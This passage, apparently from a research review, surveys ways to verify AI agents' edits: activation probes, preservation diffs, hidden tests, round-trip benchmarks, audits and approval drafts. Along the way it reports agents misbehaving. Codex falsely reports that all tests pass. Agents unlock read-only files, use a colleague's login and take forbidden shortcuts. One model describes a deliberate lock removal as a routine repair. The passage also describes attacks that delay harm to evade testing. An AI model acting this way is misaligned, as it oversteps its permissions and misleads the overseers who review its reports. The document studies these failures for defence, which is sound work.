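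The model, GLM-5.3-Flash, worked on real software problems with only a shell. In 200 sessions it was told to fix the problem, and in 100 it was told to investigate without changing any existing file. After every command, the harness compared the files with copies from the start of the session. A command counted as an overwrite if at least one original file had different content or was gone. Of the 7,914 commands, 546 were overwrites.

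The probe could score well just by learning that Python commands change files more often than searches do. To prevent this, Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, from a similar point in another session. The probe then had to distinguish Python scripts that changed the project's files from Python scripts that didn't. Sarfati trained it on eight code repositories and used four others for the final test.

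The probe read 4,096 numbers from one layer of the model after the model had started a tool call but before it had written any of the command. Sarfati measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen overwrite gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless command. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the method used | Test commands | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
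| Activations, before the command | All 350 | 0.986 |
| The finished command, read by a simple text classifier | All 350 | 0.966 |
| Activations, with a probe trained only to recognize Python commands | All 350 | 0.655 |
| Activations, before the command | 156 with written reasoning | 0.994 |
| The model's reasoning, read by Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 156 | 0.893 |
| The model's reasoning, by word counts | The same 156 | 0.893 |
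| The model's reasoning, by a tuned list of keywords | The same 156 | 0.786 |

The model wrote no reasoning before 194 of the 350 commands, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had no text to judge. The probe still scored 0.978 on those 194. With a threshold chosen on the training repositories, it caught 166 of 177 overwrites (94%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 175 matched harmless commands (3%).

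The matching was important because most of the score of an earlier probe, trained on the sessions with the editing tool, came from detecting which tool the model was about to use. That probe scored 0.981, and knowing only the tool gave 0.959.

The comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 is less informative than the large difference suggests, because that judge was given only the reasoning and a short description of the setting. None of the comparisons used a capable language model that could read the command itself. The probe's clearest advantage is that it gives a result before the agent has written the command.

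The probe was weakest on commands like `python build_report.py`. Most of its 11 misses were indirect overwrites, such as running a code generator or a script that the model had written several steps earlier. Its false alarms were mostly failed edits. These errors suggest that the probe detects the model's intention to edit a file, so it can miss changes made by a program the model runs.

The experiment also never tested the probe on a forbidden overwrite. In the 100 sessions where the model was told to leave existing files alone, it changed none of them, so all the overwrites came from sessions in which it was allowed to edit. An agent that ignores an instruction or follows a planted one might have different activations from one that is allowed to edit. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers using a model through an online service normally don't have.

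Sarfati recommends pairing the probe with an exact control, such as a snapshot or write-protected files. If snapshots add as little overhead as those in YoloFS, a system can take one before every command, which makes the probe less useful. A warning that an existing file is about to change also isn't very useful for the pricing page, because the user asked for a change. Even an accurate probe would flag both the correct page and the one with the altered refund line.

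### Effects that come later

A staged run shows what a command does now, but some writes take effect only after the user has accepted them. Suppose the agent adds this code to the program that displays the company's prices:

```
team_price = 30
if today >= date(2027, 3, 1):
    team_price = 36
```

A test in February shows the right price. A person reading these three lines would notice the problem, but in a large program the date and the new price could be in different files. Testing with the clock set to March would also reveal it, if somebody thought to try that date. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of observing a single run. They add that an attacker could detect the test environment, delay the harm or divide it among several commands that each look harmless.

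Caper's judge has instructions to look for anything a command sets up to run later, for example at the next startup or build. On the SABER tasks about programs that keep running or start again later, the share that ended in harm fell from 20.4% without approval to 7.4% with Caper. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, however, the share was 18.5%, compared with 16.7% for the classifier. The benchmark has only 64 such tasks, so the last two figures could easily differ by chance.

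A more direct way to test settings is to run the program that reads them. The software company could start a copy of its billing program with the new settings and request a refund for an invented customer in her sixth month. If the program rejects the request, the refund terms have changed, whatever the settings file appears to mean. The test covers only that customer and that version of the program, and a later update could give the same setting a different effect.

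An agent's notes are harder to test because no fixed program interprets them. If the agent writes "refunds apply to the first payment only" in its memory file, the sentence might have no effect for months and then shape a reply to a customer. A check can examine that reply when the agent sends it, if the reply passes through the same system. Likewise, Caper can observe the effects of planted code if an agent's later command runs it, but not if the code first runs in a nightly job or a customer's browser.

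## Comparing the result with the request after the write

Once an agent has saved a page or a script has finished, a check can open the result instead of predicting it, but it still needs something to compare the result with. Researchers who test agents usually prepare a correct final state, a set of tests or a list of what must stay the same before the agent starts. A user with a small request seldom prepares anything, but the old file already records what must stay the same.

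### A correct answer prepared in advance

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents at a simulated bank. Each agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up the bank's procedures and calls tools that change a database. For each of the benchmark's 97 tasks, somebody worked out by hand what the database should contain at the end. An agent passes only if its database matches that target and it made every required call with the right arguments.

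This is a strict standard, because the median task needs eight writes and one mistake can fail the task. With exactly the documents it needed, DeepSeek-v4-Pro gave the right arguments in 72.2% of its writes but passed only 46.2% of the tasks.

Final-state comparison suits bank records because each field usually has one right value. The pricing page could describe the annual plan in many acceptable ways, so a program can't judge the agent's page by whether it matches a reference page. The user also has no finished page to compare it with, which is why they asked the agent to write one.

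Even researchers find it hard to specify a correct result. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks and criteria for success. People audited 20 of the tasks and judged the criteria valid in only 70% of them.

### Tests that the agent can't read

A hidden test runs the finished work and checks how it behaves, so many different versions can pass. The agent can't tailor its work to the test because it can't read the test.

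In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026), independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri used hidden tests to study how one rules file affected four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri built 20 small web applications and wrote 5 to 12 tests for each before running any agent. Claude Code worked on all 20 applications and the other agents on about 12 each. The agents did the same tasks with no rules file, with a 278-word file of coding rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length.

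Across the four agents, the work passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without a file, 90.9% with the rules file and 97.0% with the neutral one. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% without a file to 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

One rule caused the drop. It required certain parts of an application, such as those that take payments, to reject any request without an idempotency key, an identifier that keeps the application from carrying out the same request twice. Codex added this requirement in places the tasks hadn't mentioned. The hidden tests sent no key, so the application rejected their requests. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests Codex had written did pass, but the work failed more than half of the hidden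 tests.

Codex may not have done anything wrong. The rules file also told agents to do exactly what each task asked and to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading is defensible. A hidden test measures whether the result matches the test writer's reading of the request, so after a failure someone has to return to the request and decide which reading is right. The 11 steps are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only four applications and later steps inherited the first step's error.

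Dhuri separately ran fixed checkers over the finished code to find broken rules, such as the rule against building database queries out of text. The checkers flagged 31 places. Dhuri read each one without knowing which file the agent had received and found all 31 to be false alarms.

Few users will write tests for a request that takes one sentence. A test for the pricing page could check for "$12" and "$30", but it couldn't check whether the new paragraph describes the annual plan correctly.

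### Comparing only what should stay the same

A preservation diff compares the old and new versions, but only in the parts that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Let *s* be the old page, *t* the new one, and *P* a function that extracts the protected parts. The write passes if

P(t) = P(s)

Suppose the agent's edit to the pricing page makes the following changes. A minus sign marks a line from the old page, and a plus sign marks a line from the new one.

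```
- Two plans for every team
+ Three plans for every team
  Basic: $12 a month
  Team: $30 a month
+ Team, paid annually: $300 a year
- Full refund within 30 days of payment.
+ Full refund within 30 days of first payment.
```

Here *P* extracts the two monthly prices and the refund line. The prices are the same in both versions but the refund line differs, so the write fails. The heading also changed, but it isn't protected, so the comparison allows this sensible correction, which the line-by-line rule in the Sapien policy would have rejected.

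| Constraint | What the comparison establishes |
|---|---|
| Monthly prices stay as they are | They did |
| The refund line stays as it is | It didn't |
| The refund terms keep their effect | Nothing, if the line is intact but a new sentence elsewhere limits it |
| Add the annual plan | There is a new line about one, but somebody has to judge it |
| The annual price is right | Nothing, without the price list |
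| Name no customers | Only the added lines need reading, if the old page named nobody |
| Write only to `site/pricing.md` | Whether the agent kept to this, if the comparison covers every file it could change |

To check the result, the user only needs to keep a copy of the old page and say what to protect, without knowing the correct final page. The pricing request says what to protect but, like most requests, is incomplete. It doesn't mention the phone number at the foot of the page, which the user surely expects to stay.

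The check could instead protect everything outside the section where the agent may write. That would keep the phone number intact, but the check would again count the corrected heading as a violation. A reasonable compromise is to block changes to the parts the user named and show the user any other change outside the annual-plan section.

How a test scores damage also matters. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) presents OfficeEditBench, a test of whether AI systems preserve the rest of an office document while editing it. It gives each attempt a score out of 100 and a strict pass or fail. On each of the first four easy tasks, Codex scored 90 and failed. The strict result is the useful one for a user who said to leave the refund terms alone, because a page that is 90% right can still have the wrong terms.

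### Twenty edits to the same document

A preservation diff is harder to use when the agent is supposed to reorganize the whole document, since few lines stay in place. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) scored such edits without preparing a correct result for each. They had the model make an edit and then reverse it.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark, which Microsoft released in April 2026, has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 5 to 10 possible edits, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

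Every edit has an instruction to make it and another to reverse it. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model *M* starts with document *s* and follows both instructions, it produces

ŝ = M(M(s, edit), reverse edit)

The model makes the edit and reverses it in separate sessions, so it can't copy the original document during the reversal. If it does both steps perfectly, the original comes back unchanged, and any difference between the original *s* and the result *ŝ* counts as damage. The main test repeats this for ten round trips, or 20 interactions, without repairing earlier damage.

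An ordinary text comparison would penalize harmless changes, such as writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg. Each domain therefore has its own parser, a program that extracts the document's contents into a fixed structure. For a recipe, the parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which contribute 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while reordering the ingredients has no effect.

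The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows six of them, with scores out of 100. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
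| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. A model counted as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models met that standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

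Models often got through several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points in a single one. These critical failures accounted for at least 80% of every model's total loss. Finding that a few edits went well is therefore weak evidence that the next one will.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly kept it but made errors in it. A check that counts rows or looks for missing sections would catch many of the deletions. The check has to compare values to catch a row whose amount has changed.

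Larger documents were damaged more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Four GPT models scored an average of 6 points lower when they could read files, write files and run code than when they returned the edited text directly. Even with these tools, GPT-5.4 wrote out the text of files itself about half the time, which can change text the model only meant to copy. The setup had no dedicated tool for replacing one passage, the kind that the model in Sarfati's coding sessions used for nearly all its edits.

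### What the 25% measures

The headline figure is a loss of score, which depends on the weights the researchers chose. A recipe that came back with every ingredient and step but no tips would lose 20 points, even if the tips were only one sentence long.

A round trip can also hide mistakes. If a model converts a ledger to euros at the wrong rate and then converts it back at the same rate, the original amounts return and the model scores 100, even though the euro version was wrong. A model that ignored both instructions would also score 100. Laban and colleagues report checking that the models attempted the edits.

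Discussion of the paper led Microsoft Research to publish a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, on 15 May 2026. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that didn't measure whether models completed tasks or satisfied users. It adds that the tool setup was simple and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools. This is a fair limit on the finding, but it also means that a product's reliability depends partly on the kind of checks the benchmark left out.

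The models tested are no longer the newest, and scores were rising quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate for current agents.

For a single request, the results after two interactions are more relevant. By then the three best models had lost about 5%, and between 6.5% and 13.9% of their runs contained a critical failure. An annual plan on a short page should be easier, because the benchmark's edits were deliberately complex and models did better on local changes than on reorganizing a document. The 20-interaction results matter more for a page that agents edit for a year without anybody comparing it with an earlier version.

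The researchers also tried general measures of similarity, including ratings from GPT-5.4, but these explained at most 25% of the variation in the parsers' scores. Some of the disagreement could come from parser errors, since the researchers treated the parsers' scores as the standard. Still, the result suggests that asking a model how similar two documents are is a poor way to find a changed amount, so code should compare whatever it can extract.

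### Violations that the finished file doesn't show

An agent can break a rule on the way to the right result. At the simulated bank, for example, agents had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything.

Lim and colleagues replayed each agent's calls and counted a task as a violation if any write came before a successful call to the verification tool. They needed to check only the order of the calls, not any content. Their list of writes includes transferring a customer to a human employee, so an agent that cautiously handed over an unverified customer would also count as breaking the rule.

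They compared three agents: a plain agent, an agent with skill files (written instructions for the bank's procedures), and an agent that ordinary code moved through fixed phases. They tested five models under two conditions, either with the right documents supplied or with a search tool that often missed them. In most of these ten combinations, the plain agent broke the rule in 10% of tasks or fewer. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, at 41.7% with the right documents and 12.5% with search, and Qwen3.5-Flash, at 14.6% with search.

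Skill files reduced those three rates to 15.6%, 1.0% and 3.1%. But with the right documents supplied, Haiku's success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. The fixed phases reduced Haiku's violations to 11.7% and its successes to 5.3%. They didn't guarantee compliance, because the code sometimes identified the agent's phase incorrectly and let a write through. A simpler control, in which the software refused any write before verification, worked better. With it, none of DeepSeek-v4-Pro's 467 writes broke the rule, and the model passed 49.0% of the tasks, compared with 46.2% without it.

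The measured rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks when a weaker model played the customer, and in 10.4% with the model used in the final tests. Either figure wouldn't necessarily hold for a company's own customers.

Dhuri also used records of calls to test forbidden actions. In one case, a service refused a request while its documentation mentioned an old route marked "do not use". A gate compared every request with a fixed list, blocked the forbidden ones and logged them. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and five is too few to show whether the file helped. Because of an error in the study's script, neither group was run without the gate, so we don't know what the file does when nothing else stops the agent.

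When a rule hasn't been reduced to a list of forbidden calls, a judge can check it by reading the record. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (November 2026) took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway through. The model under test continued the work while a second model played the user and invented the results of tool calls. A judge then received the whole record and decided whether one specific behaviour had occurred after the cut. Each session was run with three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

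| Situation | What counted as a violation | Share of audits with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6%, depending on the model |
| The user only asks questions | Creating, editing or deleting a file | GPT-5.6 Terra 6%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 15%, Kimi K3 31% |
| The file that the agent needs to edit is read-only | Unlocking it or getting around the lock | 87–94%, depending on the model |

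The last result is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent could reasonably take a read-only file for a fault that needs fixing. The researchers therefore repeated those audits with a CLAUDE.md file that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not break this rule in any audit, while Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100. Stating the constraint changed the agents' behaviour a great deal and made it clear what to count as a violation.

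Comparing the files would settle the question-only audits more simply, since any change breaks the rule. But people may not want so strict a rule. A person who checked ten of those verdicts disagreed with the judge on three because the agent had changed only comments or documentation, although the judge had applied the written definition correctly. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that careful readers who agree on what changed can still disagree on whether it matters.

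Cao and colleagues measured how often agents commit such violations while still producing good results. Each of their 648 tasks offers a permitted way to do the work and a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. They detected shortcuts by checking the agent's calls against a fixed list of forbidden ones, and used a judge to decide whether the agent had done the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92.3% of runs but took a forbidden shortcut in 57.1%, and only 39.9% of runs succeeded without one. The researchers kept only tasks on which test models had taken the shortcut, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they do show that a finished email reveals little about what the agent read to write it.

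### Drafts and the people who review them

A person can judge questions that these methods leave open, such as whether the annual plan's description is right, without tests or a model answer. But the person must see the change before it takes effect.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that turns an agent's writes into drafts by default. A person approves or rejects each draft through a separate interface, but an administrator can allow some writes to run directly for a limited time. Staged file systems such as YoloFS also give the user time to review local files, while OpenPort is for applications that agents reach over a network.

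A delay creates two new problems. One is that the agent might submit something other than what the server had assessed. For risky writes, OpenPort can therefore calculate a hash of the tool *t*, the content *x* and a summary of the expected impact *I*:

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

*C* puts the data in a standard format, and *H* is the hash function. The server rejects the write if the hash doesn't match. For the pricing page, the impact summary could be the preservation diff.

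The page may also change while the draft is waiting for approval. Suppose the agent submits its draft on Monday with the Team plan at $30. On Tuesday a colleague raises the price to $32, and on Wednesday the user approves the draft. The approval would then undo the colleague's change. OpenPort has an optional protection against this, a state witness, which is a hash of the relevant data taken when the agent prepared the write. The server recalculates the hash before carrying out the write and refuses if the data has changed.

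These controls ensure that the approved change is the one that runs, on the data it was meant for. But there is little direct evidence about whether the reviewer notices the word "first" in the refund line. The testers in Anthropic's study read commands, not edited documents. ITPro's *‘LLMs are unreliable delegates’* mentions research in which half of software developers didn't check AI-generated code, but that concerns whether people look at all, not what they notice when they do. Laban and colleagues point out that people who delegate work may also lack the time or expertise to review it.

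The quality of a review probably depends a lot on what the reviewer reads. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized that somebody had deliberately locked a file, removed the lock and described this as a routine permission repair. A user who read only that description would have seen nothing wrong. Codex's reports in Dhuri's study were also misleading, even though its own tests had passed. A reviewer should therefore start from the diff and the original request, and treat the agent's summary as a claim to check.

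Review by a careful person isn't perfectly consistent either. An earlier pass had confirmed two verdicts about agents' messages, but Dhuri overturned both after rereading them.

The software company could test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, such as an extra word in the refund line or a changed monthly price, and counting how many altered and how many unaltered drafts they reject. It could give half of the reviewers the whole page and the other half only the diff, to see whether the diff helps them find the change or leads them to miss its effect on the rest of the page.
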